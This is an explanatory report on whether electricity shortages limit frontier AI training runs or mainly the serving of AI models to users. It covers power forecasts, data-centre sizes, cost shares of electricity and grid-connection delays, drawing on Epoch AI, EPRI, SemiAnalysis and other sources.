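# Whether electricity limits constrain frontier AI training or mainly deployment

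## Training, serving users and the electricity each needs

Artificial intelligence companies use electricity to train models and to serve them. Training means running very large computations that adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and serving means running the finished model to answer users. Both happen in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the worldwide power draw of AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable with the peak demand of New York state.

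In many places, new electricity supply is arriving more slowly than AI companies want. Some people who follow the industry think the shortage holds back frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models of their time. Others think those runs go ahead regardless and the shortage limits deployment, meaning how many people and firms can use the models, how heavily, and how soon.

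### Power, energy and the number of chips

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) continuously for a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh), because a year has 8,760 hours. Seattle uses about 9,000 GWh a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, so the city averages roughly 1 GW. In practice, data centres average only 60–80% of their capacity on Epoch AI's figures, because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW site would use about 5,300 to 7,000 GWh a year.

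Companies struggle mainly to get enough power capacity, the most electricity a site can draw at once. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) explains that the American grid has electricity to spare most of the time because its builders sized it for peaks in demand, such as heatwaves. A utility may therefore have plenty of energy to sell over the year but be unable to promise another gigawatt on the hottest afternoon.

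A site's electrical capacity limits how many chips it can run, and less than half of that power reaches the chips (GPUs). Epoch AI estimates the overheads from reference designs for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs alone, because they also contain ordinary processors, links between chips and storage. Switches between servers and management machines multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4 at peak operation. The site therefore needs 2.44 times the power its GPUs use. About 41 of every 100 megawatts (MW) entering the site run the GPUs, 22 the rest of the servers, 9 the other computing equipment and 29 the building, mostly its cooling (figures are rounded). Actual sites vary, since some types of chiller need up to twice the electricity of others.

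*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that 10 GW is enough for about 3.7 million GPUs of this generation, so a 1 GW site can run at most around 370,000. Epoch AI also found that the energy efficiency of leading AI GPUs has improved by about 40% a year. This loosens the limit, but an existing site benefits only when its owner replaces the hardware.

### Four kinds of computing

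"Training" covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, which have rather different needs. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts (called rollouts), and the grades guide further changes to the model. Developers run experiments around both stages, including failed runs and designs they later abandon. Serving means running the trained model for users. It is often called "inference", but that word strictly means running a trained model to produce output for any purpose, so it also covers rollouts.

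| Activity | Needs one location | Tolerates interruption | Needs to be near users | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Traditionally yes, now in dispute | Yes | No | One very large block of power for weeks or months |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | No, though the updating of the model stays central | Yes | No | Large |
| Experiments | Mostly no, since they are many separate jobs | Yes | No | Probably larger than the final runs |
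| Serving | No | Poorly, for live requests | Only for some uses | Equal to training or larger, on most expectations |

Pretraining is often thought to need a single site because of how chips share the work. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of data, and all the groups must combine their results before the model is updated. In a large run this happens every few seconds, and slow links leave expensive hardware idle. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a report from the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis, gives a rule of thumb that the racks of one cluster should be within 30 metres of the network core. In its report on decentralised training, Epoch AI rejects the idea that large pretraining runs need one contiguous site, and calculates that dedicated fibre could join sites thousands of kilometres apart with little loss of speed. This is only a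 calculation, and Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get them.

Reinforcement learning is easier to split into separate parts. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a training system, divides each step into three stages: generating attempts, computing their rewards and updating the model. In the synchronous version, no step can begin until every attempt from the previous one has finished, so a few long attempts delay everything else. Asynchronous versions let the stages overlap, but some attempts then come from a slightly out-of-date copy of the model. Engineers limit how far out of date the copy can be by requiring that *v* − *w* not exceed a chosen number *K*, where *v* is the current version of the model in training and *w* is the version that made the attempt.

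A rule like this lets rollouts and model updates run on different machines. *Part II* (2025), which presents the ROLL Flash system, puts them on separate resources and runs them in parallel. *AuroraRL* (2026) moves the rollouts to other regions and other cloud providers. It sets *K* at one, and its central trainer sends out only the parts of the model that have changed, over links of up to 10 gigabits per second. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary connection of that speed could carry pretraining updates in under a second only for models of up to 560 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. So a company can generate rollouts wherever it finds spare power, but the trainer still needs a well-equipped cluster.

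Training of every kind also copes better with interruption than serving users does, because users are waiting for answers. Software saves the state of a training run at intervals (a checkpoint), and operators can slow or suspend the job and resume it from there, as *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes. Large runs need checkpoints anyway, because chips fail and halt the whole run.

*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) modelled how far a 300 MW training site and two smaller inference sites could cut their power use to help a grid. The training site supplied 84.1% of the reduction, 176.83 megawatt-hours against 33.34 from the inference sites. Much of that gap comes from the size of the sites and the modelling assumptions, so the result illustrates the difference in flexibility more than it measures it. The modellers assumed that training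 chips could fall to about 52% of normal power, but inference chips only to about 78%, and only for work that could wait. Live requests had to run at full quality.

A field trial offers firmer evidence, though on a much smaller scale. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports tests on 256 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, with mixtures of training, fine-tuning (adapting a finished model) and inference. Software cut the cluster's power during grid events for two local utilities, and every job still finished within its agreed service limits. Operators therefore have some room to reduce the power used for serving as well. They can change how many requests they admit, where they send them and how many the chips process together, though *Inference as Flexibility* (2026) cautions that such cuts affect how quickly users get their output.

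Grid engineers therefore see training as the natural load to turn down. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) even treats inference as the primary service and training as the load that operators adjust around it. But these studies concern shortages that last minutes or hours, and pausing a run for an afternoon does not help a company that lacks a gigawatt all year.

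Distance from users matters only for serving models, not for training them, and perhaps less than people assume. Companies are building training centres in remote parts of Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, according to INFORMS (2026), the operations research society. For serving, *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls for a broad network of smaller sites close to customers, because data takes time to travel. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this delay matters little for chatbots. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word reply. The delay may matter more for self-driving cars and AI-driven video games. An American government advisory board, cited in eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, also says some inference could be routed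 between regions when speed is not critical.

Volume is the least certain of the four properties. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that AI power demand split about equally between training, experiments and inference, but Ostrovsky cites estimates that final runs take less than a quarter of research spending on computing at three developers. If those estimates are typical, experiments use much more computing than final runs. Anthropic notes that many expect serving users to need at least as much as training, and Patel and colleagues expected in 2024 that serving would become the larger of the two. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* reports that models that reason at length before they answer also shift energy use from occasional training bursts to daily operation.

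### Origins of the dispute, 2023–2024

Forecasts of AI's power demand rose steeply within about a year. A leading 2023 forecast, cited in Anthropic's report, was that AI data centres would need 14–19 GW worldwide by 2028. In early 2024, SemiAnalysis put the 2028 figure at roughly 80 GW, counting only the computing equipment and not cooling.

Around the same time, Elon Musk told a conference that electrical transformers would run short next, followed by electricity. He predicted that within a year companies would be unable to find enough electricity for all their chips. Patel and colleagues thought he was mostly right about the physical limits but wrong about the pace. He said AI computing was growing tenfold every six months, while they measured growth of 50–60% a quarter, or slightly more than a doubling every six months. In their example, a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 chips needed 28.4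 MW for its computing equipment. By October of that year, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was telling policymakers that staying at the frontier would probably require five-gigawatt clusters within five years.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI data centres kept growing and reached about 30 GW of capacity worldwide by the end of 2025. This rules out the crudest prediction, that electricity limits would stop growth altogether, but it doesn't show how much more companies would have built with unlimited power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said on a podcast that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

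### Two opposed arguments

Electricity shortages may constrain training more than serving users, because a frontier run needs a great deal of power in one place and few places can supply it. A utility with 100 MW to spare in each of ten towns could support ten useful serving sites, but none of them could host the run. A shortage would then shrink the largest run first, while serving grew wherever smaller amounts of power were available. Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that a lack of data centre capacity especially limited training, because its chips generally had to be located together, whereas inference depended on the total capacity of various regions. A year later, Anthropic similarly distinguished between training, which needed large amounts of electricity at several particular locations, and inference, which needed a nationwide network.

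The argument depends on its first premise, that a training run must take place at a single site. If companies can spread a run over several sites, scattered power capacity is as useful for training as for serving users. Rollouts and experiments account for a growing share of training and research computing, and they can run at separate sites, which weakens the premise even where pretraining stays at one site.

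Those who think electricity limits affect serving more than training argue that a company has to divide a limited amount of computing capacity between the two. Because it is racing its competitors to the next model, it first reserves the capacity it needs for a frontier training run. Any shortage then falls on serving, which is the larger and faster-growing use, and users face usage limits, slower replies, higher prices or delayed features.

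This argument assumes that companies protect training when power is short, which facts about electricity alone can't establish. Serving users brings in the revenue that pays for the next training run, so a company short of power also has a reason to protect its customers. It could instead cut experiments, which would spare both the final training run and customers for a while but set back later models somewhat.

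The two arguments are more compatible than they look because they describe different shortages. The first concerns large blocks of power at single sites, and the second concerns a company's total capacity across all its sites. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, an economist at University College Dublin interviewed by Live Science, sees the present problem mainly as local bottlenecks, because large data centres are being built faster than grids and approvals can keep up. His description fits the first argument better, but enough local delays also leave a company short of capacity overall, which is the shortage the second argument describes.

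### Ceiling, delay or higher cost

Economists call an input a binding constraint when a little more of it would raise output and more of the other inputs would not. Power is the binding constraint if chips sit in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection, while chips are the constraint if a data center with power stands half empty. A Stanford course page gives an example in which energy capacity grows 15% a year and chip production grows 45%, so it labels energy the binding input. But growth rates alone cannot show which input is binding, because an input that starts with a large surplus can grow slowly for years before it runs short. Power can also limit one activity but not another, or limit data centers in Virginia but not in Texas.

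Where electricity is a constraint, it can limit growth, delay it or make it more expensive. Growth in training runs or services stops if no more power is available on any terms within the period that matters. The think tank CSIS raises this possibility in *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, which likens the training of modern models to an always-on industrial process. Growth is delayed if the power arrives late. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI expected power bottlenecks to add months, not years, to construction times in the United States. Growth becomes more expensive if a company has to pay extra to get power on time. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power for them, so tripling the power price would raise the combined bill by only about 18%.

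A training run that starts six months late produces its model roughly six months late, but a service that turns customers away for six months may permanently lose some of them.

A delay in getting power can also look like a fixed limit, because the amount companies plan for keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, the power used by the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company that was always six months behind schedule would have only about two thirds of the power it had planned for at any given time, but its training runs would still be growing as fast as everyone else's.

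## How much power a frontier training run draws

Developers rarely publish how much power a training run draws, but outsiders can estimate it from the amount of computation, the length of the run and the hardware. The size of the draw affects whether electricity limits constrain training or mainly deployment, because many existing data centres can power a 150 MW run but none can power one of 5 GW.

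### From operations to gigawatts

Engineers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications of decimal numbers. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (seconds of training × peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak achieved)

and the power capacity it needs is

power = chips × power of one chip × allowance for servers, networking, cooling and losses.

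Most large training runs achieve 30–40% of their chips' peak speed, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American non-profit that researches electric power. This share, called utilisation, is low partly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another.

In its study of decentralised training, Epoch AI estimates how much computation a 10 GW cluster could perform. A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 132 kilowatts (kW). Adding 10% for other computing equipment and multiplying by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses gives 196 kW per rack, so 10 GW supplies about 51,000 racks. Each rack can perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 8-bit precision, a number format that trades accuracy for speed, and together the racks peak at roughly 2 × 10²². At 30% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they complete about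 5 × 10²⁸ operations, around 100 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in October 2025.

The same arithmetic fits Grok 3, which xAI trained on about 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, possibly for around 120 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit precision, so at 35% utilisation over 120 days the cluster would have completed 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, close to EPRI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁶. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, but an eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, and the extra equipment in a large cluster raises this to about 1,500 watts. A hundred thousand chips therefore need 150 MW, which matches the site's peak capacity at the time.

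The formula also implies that a developer short of power can train for longer or use its chips more efficiently. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but IFP calculates that its cluster was only six times as fast. OpenAI trained it for 95 days instead of 15 and achieved 33% of the chips' peak speed instead of 20%.

IFP argued in 2024 that developers had little room left to save power by using chips more fully or training for longer. Perfect utilisation, which is unattainable in practice, would cut the required computing speed by a factor of 2.5. Stretching a run from GPT-4's length to 14 months would cut it by a factor of 4.4. Beyond 14 months, a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Together the two measures give a factor of 11, which offsets only 18 months of growth if training computation increases fivefold a year, as IFP assumed.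 A longer run also delays the finished model.

A given amount of power can therefore support runs of very different sizes. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 GW could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The largest of these runs would perform six times as many operations as the 10 GW example on half the power. Part of the gap comes from run length, since the earlier analysis allowed runs of up to nine months. The rest is presumably because the earlier analysis assumed better chips, as the 10 GW example uses hardware that was already on the market.

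### The forecast for 2030

To forecast the power of future runs, EPRI rewrites the formula in terms of annual growth:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Round figures for past growth give 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27-fold growth a year, close to the 2.2-fold growth measured directly. The forecast keeps the same growth in computation but changes the other two inputs.

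| | Past growth per year | Assumption to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold (range 3.6 to 4.9) |
| Run length | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Energy efficiency of hardware | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Power of the largest runs | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold (range 2.2 to 2.9) |

EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly because many runs already last about 100 days and competition pushes developers to release models often. Its lower efficiency figure is the average of two historical trends. The higher figure adds one doubling, spread over five years, from the move to 8-bit training. A simulation draws values at random from the three ranges, and 80% of the results fall between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold growth a year.

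Different publications give the 2030 figure as more than 4 GW, 4 to 16 GW or about 10 GW, all of which are consistent with one calculation. The fitted trend stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, somewhat below Grok 3's draw. (EPRI's text rounds this to 100 MW, but 80 MW reproduces the published range.) Five years of growth from 80 MW gives 4.1 GW at 2.2-fold a year, 9.5 GW at the central rate of 2.6-fold and 16.4 GW at 2.9-fold. EPRI's summary gives only the bottom of the range, Epoch AI's account of the forecast gives the whole range, and the 10 GW cluster in the decentralised-training study is close to the central figure.

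Anthropic expected much faster growth than EPRI. In July 2025 it anticipated using a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, whereas EPRI's range for 2028 is 1–2 GW. EPRI also cites an Anthropic prediction of 5 GW by 2027, but says it was far above the historical trend and came with no concrete plan for such a cluster.

EPRI's forecast exceeds the historical trend mainly because EPRI assumes that developers who can't lengthen their training runs will build bigger clusters instead. This assumption is a weak point, since developers might accept slower growth in computation. EPRI acknowledges this and therefore shows the 2.2-fold trend separately as a more cautious projection. Better chips raise a similar problem, because a company with a fixed power supply would probably use them to train larger models, leaving its power draw unchanged. Cost could also slow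 the growth. At Epoch AI's prices, the racks for a 10 GW cluster would cost about $150 billion and the buildings another $90 billion.

EPRI's forecast estimates how much power developers will want if they keep scaling at the present rate. EPRI did not model the supply of electricity in any detail, so the forecast is not evidence that utilities can deliver that much.

### The largest sites in 2026

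Grok 3 and Grok 4 appear to be the latest individual training runs with public power estimates, at about 150 MW. For 2026, the best available check on the forecast is the size of the sites where companies could do a training run.

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 398 MW in June 2025 and 946 MW in June 2026. The first and last figures alone imply a doubling every eleven months. A ten-month doubling is 2.3-fold growth a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range. The record passed 1 GW in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW in November, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW.

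These figures cover only computing equipment, while EPRI's forecast includes cooling and losses. To add these, Epoch AI by default multiplies the equipment's power by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for others. That gives about 1.24 GW for New Carlisle and 1.32 GW for Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 needs more power in total even though its computing equipment needs less. The ranking is uncertain, since Epoch AI expects one estimate in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

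Extending EPRI's forecast to November 2026 gives a frontier run of roughly 340 to 560 MW. The largest sites have two to four times that, enough to power a run of the forecast size at a single site. This doesn't show that any of them has hosted such a run, because a site's power may be split among users and jobs. Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor use Colossus 2 alongside xAI, and even a site with a single user can run many jobs at once. A site's power capacity is therefore an upper limit on a single-site run, and actual runs may be much smaller.

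Epoch AI finds that computing capacity at the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. Power has grown 2.3-fold a year, so computing per watt has risen about 40% a year, the same rate at which leading chips have improved. The computation used in the largest runs has grown faster still, at 4.2-fold a year, and the difference is explained by runs getting about 26% longer each year. If run length grows by only 10–20% a year from now on, as EPRI assumes, the computation in a run that fills the largest site would grow 3.6-fold to 3.9-fold a year. To maintain 4.2-fold growth, developers would have to build sites faster, make better use of chips or join several sites together.

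Sites now under construction point to slower growth in power. Epoch AI projects a record of 1,531 MW in February 2027 and 2,263 MW in May 2028, when Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach full size. That is little more than a doubling in 19 months, whereas the recent pace would bring the record to about 3.8 GW. Part of the slowdown may come from Epoch AI listing planned sites only after construction has begun. A project that starts in 2027 could still take the record. With cooling, Fairwater would need about 2.7 GW, enough for EPRI's 1–2 GW run in 2028 but only about half of what Anthropic anticipated for that year.

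### One run and total AI capacity

A single run uses a small part of all AI computing. Epoch AI based its estimate of 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 on chip sales, adding up the power of chips from the five largest makers and multiplying by 2.5 to cover the rest of each facility. New Carlisle's power in November 2026 equals about 4% of that total, though the total has grown since the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, thirteen of the largest American sites together held only about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

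Estimates for the United States differ partly because they start from different baselines. EPRI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. Other forecasters start from a baseline of about 40 GW for all American data centres, most of which did no AI work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also counts every kind of data centre, although it expects AI to use most of the power. Anthropic based its estimate of at least 50 GW by 2028 on this forecast, on others including SemiAnalysis's, and on the American share of data centre power, which is almost half of the world total.

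| Projection for the United States | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, 2030, investment grows 5% a year | AI | 30 GW |
| EPRI, 2030, investment grows 40% a year | AI | 50 GW |
| EPRI, 2030, from the trend in installed chips | AI | 60 GW |
| EPRI, 2030, from a rapid expansion of chip production | AI | 70 GW |
| Anthropic, 2028 | AI | At least 50 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, 2028 | AI computing equipment, without cooling | 56 GW |
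| Earlier Epoch AI estimate, 2030, growth of 15% a year | All data centres | 90 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, 2028 | All data centres | 74–132 GW |

EPRI's baseline now looks low. Growth of 64–70% a year from 10 GW would have brought the worldwide total to 16 or 17 GW by the end of 2025, little more than half of the later estimate. The two figures come from different data, so growth alone does not explain the gap, but the gap still makes the 30 GW projection for 2030 hard to believe unless investment falls sharply.

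Totals based on company announcements, by contrast, are too high. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW and that half of those built will reach their planned power, leaving about a quarter of the planned power in active use. That may be slightly too low, because a site that falls short of its plan still uses some power. Plans can also far exceed what is already running. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW running at its American sites, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW there by 2029. By November, the computing equipment alone at Stargate's Abilene site had reached 824 MW.

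A run drawing 4 to 16 GW in 2030 would take 8–32% of an American total of 50 GW, a larger share than today, if the whole run were in the country. Several companies are likely to train at that scale at the same time, and Anthropic estimated that frontier training would need 20–25 GW by 2028, up to half of the 50 GW total it estimated. Frontier runs could then compete directly with serving users for power, which a single run hardly does today.

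National totals are also a poor guide to whether one place can supply a run. Ten gigawatts is less than 1% of America's roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity, but it is more than the country's largest power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, can produce. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6–7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, has said that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Even Grok 3's cluster, at 150 MW, equalled 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand.

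### The effect of reinforcement learning

Most training runs behind these trends were mainly pretraining. Models that reason at length before they answer depend more on reinforcement learning, and they also improve with more computation at the time of use. Developers might therefore put additional computing into serving and let training runs grow more slowly.

EPRI considers it premature to predict such a slowdown. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, and OpenAI has reported that more of it consistently improves reasoning. Better training also makes each answer cheaper to produce, so companies have more reason to spend on training as use grows. EPRI adds that computation has kept growing through earlier changes in method, including the shift from image recognition to language models, but accepts that reasoning models make the trend less certain.

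There is slight evidence that growth in training compute paused in 2025. Grok 3, released in February, took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI in October, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶. Growth of 4.2-fold a year would have multiplied the record by about 2.6 over those eight months. But the estimates are rough, the period is short, and Grok 3's power draw was already well above the trend.

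Reinforcement learning also lowers utilisation in the power formula, because some chips sit idle until the slowest attempts finish. The same number of operations therefore takes more chips or more days. A developer that runs pretraining and then reinforcement learning on the same cluster needs only enough capacity for whichever stage draws more power, although the two stages' durations add up.

The forecast is least reliable as a guide to the load at one site. Epoch AI based its 10 GW example on pretraining alone, as the hardest case. It expects much of the computing in a real cluster of that size to go to rollouts and generating training data, which need not happen at the same site. Training a model could therefore draw 10 GW in total without any one utility having to supply all of it.

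## Whether money can buy power soon enough

AI developers can afford to pay far more than the usual price for electricity because it is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Paying more helps only if it gets power delivered sooner, and whether it does varies greatly between power sources.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, all Nvidia GB200 systems, would cost $8.5 billion a year. The estimate includes running costs and a yearly charge for each purchase, which covers the limited life of what was bought and the cost of capital. Every $100 spent on servers and networking counts as $24 a year, and every $100 spent on buildings, which last longer, counts as $13.

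The inputs to the model imply an electricity bill of

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh = about $0.59 billion a year

where 1.14 allows for cooling and electrical losses, 0.71 is the average share of its capacity that the equipment uses, and the price is an average across the states where companies build data centres. Electricity therefore accounts for about 7% of the yearly cost. The share depends on how long the chips last. If the servers last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity falls below 5% of it. If they last seven, the cost drops to $7 billion and electricity exceeds 8%.

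Epoch AI's earlier ten-to-one ratio of chip costs to power costs fits this model if chips make up about 70% of the yearly cost and power about 7%, which would leave about 23% for buildings and everything else.

Other estimates of electricity's share are higher. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), a report by the Dutch bank's research arm, puts it at 10–15%. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a 1 GW site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn puts the yearly power bill at $1.3 billion and depreciation at six times that, so power makes up about 14% of the two combined. For a site that drew exactly 1 GW all year, that bill would mean paying almost $150 per MWh, so Foxconn probably assumed either more expensive electricity than Epoch AI did or a higher total draw.

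Electricity also looks cheap partly because Nvidia's chips are expensive. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that energy might reach 30% of the cost of a cluster if developers moved to specialised chips and Nvidia's profit margins fell.

At $80 per MWh, electricity for a site drawing a constant 1 GW costs $0.7 billion a year. Tripling the price would add $1.4 billion. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Patel and his host used a price of $10–13 billion a year for 1 GW of computing, which the extra $1.4 billion would raise by 11–14%. With Epoch AI's lower figure of $8.5 billion, the increase would be about 16%.

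Companies that generate their own power pay a much smaller premium than that. Rabobank estimates that electricity from gas generators at a data centre costs $100–165 per MWh, against $90–95 for power from the grid. Even the widest gap, $75 per MWh, adds less than $0.7 billion a year to the cost of supplying 1 GW.

### What six months are worth

Patel said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in August 2026, that computing ordinarily costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt. He said SpaceX, which now runs xAI's data centres, had completed capacity available and sold it for $25–40 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Scaled to 1 GW, his figures compare with the cost of expensive electricity as follows.

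| For 1 GW | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of electricity at triple the price, for six months | 0.7 |
| Extra cost of electricity at triple the price, for five years | 7 |
| Six months of computing at ordinary prices | 5–7.5 |
| Six months of computing at SpaceX's prices | 12.5–20 |
| Six months of revenue at Anthropic's highest rate | 25 |

Paying triple for power is clearly worthwhile if it lasts only the six months until the grid connection arrives. If the higher price lasts for the whole life of the chips, starting six months sooner roughly breaks even at ordinary prices and is profitable only when computing is scarce. The highest figures call for some caution because they come from a conversation and describe the capacity that earns the most in a very tight market. Revenue has to cover research and staff as well as computing.

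How much a company loses by waiting for power depends on whether it has already bought the chips. If it has, it gets nothing for that money while they sit in a warehouse. Patel reckons that a six-month delay is 10% of a chip's five-year working life, and the most valuable part, because computing is scarcer now than he expects it to be later. The company may be able to run the chips for an extra six months at the end, but by then they will compete with much better ones.

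A company that expects a power delay can postpone its chip order or send the chips to another site, so it keeps its capital and loses only the profit it would have made. That loss is small at ordinary prices, which do little more than cover costs. But it is very large for a company earning $50 million per megawatt, even if no chips sit idle.

Power is as small a share of the cost of serving as it is of training, because a GB200 system needs about the same electricity at about the same price whether it trains a model or answers customers. That small share is a reason to expect AI companies to outbid other users of electricity, but not a reason to expect them to protect training over serving when they run short. If anything, paying extra for power is easier to justify to investors when it is used for serving, because customers bring in money immediately.

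### Waiting for the grid

Before a data centre or a power plant can connect to the grid, the grid operator simulates how it would change the flow of power at times of peak demand. If a line or a transformer (which converts power from one voltage to another) would overload, the grid needs an upgrade before the project can connect. The applicant gets an estimate of the cost and decides whether to continue. The operator then works out the physical connection and gives a second estimate. Construction starts only after both sides sign an agreement.

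Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that power plants whose owners signed agreements in 2023 had taken a median of 34.2 months to reach that stage. The median wait for a connection was 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. Data centres join a separate but similar queue. Rabobank estimates that they wait 36 to 84 months for a grid connection but take only 12 to 24 months to build. The utility AEP Ohio said in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data centre demand in its territory until the last quarter of 2031.

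Money has little direct influence on a project's place in the queue. Operators generally take applicants in order and charge them almost nothing. Regulators wrote these rules in the early 2000s, when the grid had spare capacity and their main worry was that utilities would favour their own plants. Because applying is cheap, developers file speculative requests, and some ask to connect the same project in several places. Works in Progress reports that applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to restudy later projects, because the earlier study assumed an upgrade that nobody will now build.

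The article proposes auctioning places in a fast-track group, so that developers with the most valuable projects could pay to go first. Some grid operators have created fast tracks, but they choose projects by an administrative score rather than price. For now, a rich company can get ahead mainly by buying a firm that already has a site and a route to a connection. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $4.75 billion for the energy developer Intersect Power, and Rabobank thinks much of the deal's value lies in Intersect's sites and routes to a connection.

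High prices have also failed to attract enough power plants in time. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to pay plants to be available in a future year. In December 2025 the price reached $333.44 per megawatt-day, the most regulators allow, up from $28.92 a few years earlier. PJM still fell 6,623 MW short of its reserve target.

A data centre that needs 1 GW would pay about $0.12 billion a year at the capped price. Without the cap, it would have paid about $0.19 billion, based on PJM's estimate of the price. AI companies could easily pay either amount. But regulators were protecting every other customer from the higher price, and any new plant it attracted would still have needed equipment and its own grid connection.

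The largest AI data centres nevertheless go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is partly because their developers look for sites where the grid has spare capacity or where they can generate their own power. A typical applicant in Ohio can't count on building that quickly.

### Generating power on site

Epoch AI's forecast that power shortages would cause delays of months, not years, depends largely on companies avoiding the slow parts of the grid. Epoch AI assumed that American AI data centres would need 100 GW by 2030, a deliberately high figure equal to about 10% of the country's peak capacity. It thought gas and solar power could each supply tens of gigawatts of this, and flexible demand could provide tens more.

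Generators at the data centre itself, with or without a grid connection, are the fastest way to get large amounts of power. Rabobank gives these times from a firm order to operation, with the cost of building each kind of plant:

| Source of power | Months | Cost per kW of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | About 3 | $3,000–4,000 |
| Gas engines | 12–24 | $1,700–2,000 |
| Small turbines adapted from aircraft engines | 12–24 | No figure |
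| Solar panels, without batteries | 18–36 | $1,150–1,600 |
| Large combined-cycle gas plants | 36–84 | $2,300–2,500 |

Combined-cycle plants use the waste heat of a gas turbine to make more electricity, so they burn less fuel than the alternatives. Epoch AI gives slightly different waits, 18 to 24 months for smaller turbines and 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle turbines.

A developer can order generators while constructing the building, so power delays the chips only if it takes longer to secure than the building takes to construct. Gas engines or small turbines add a year at most, and often nothing, while a grid connection or a large gas plant adds one to six years. Epoch AI's estimate of "months" therefore fits companies that can get small generators but is too optimistic for those that depend on the grid.

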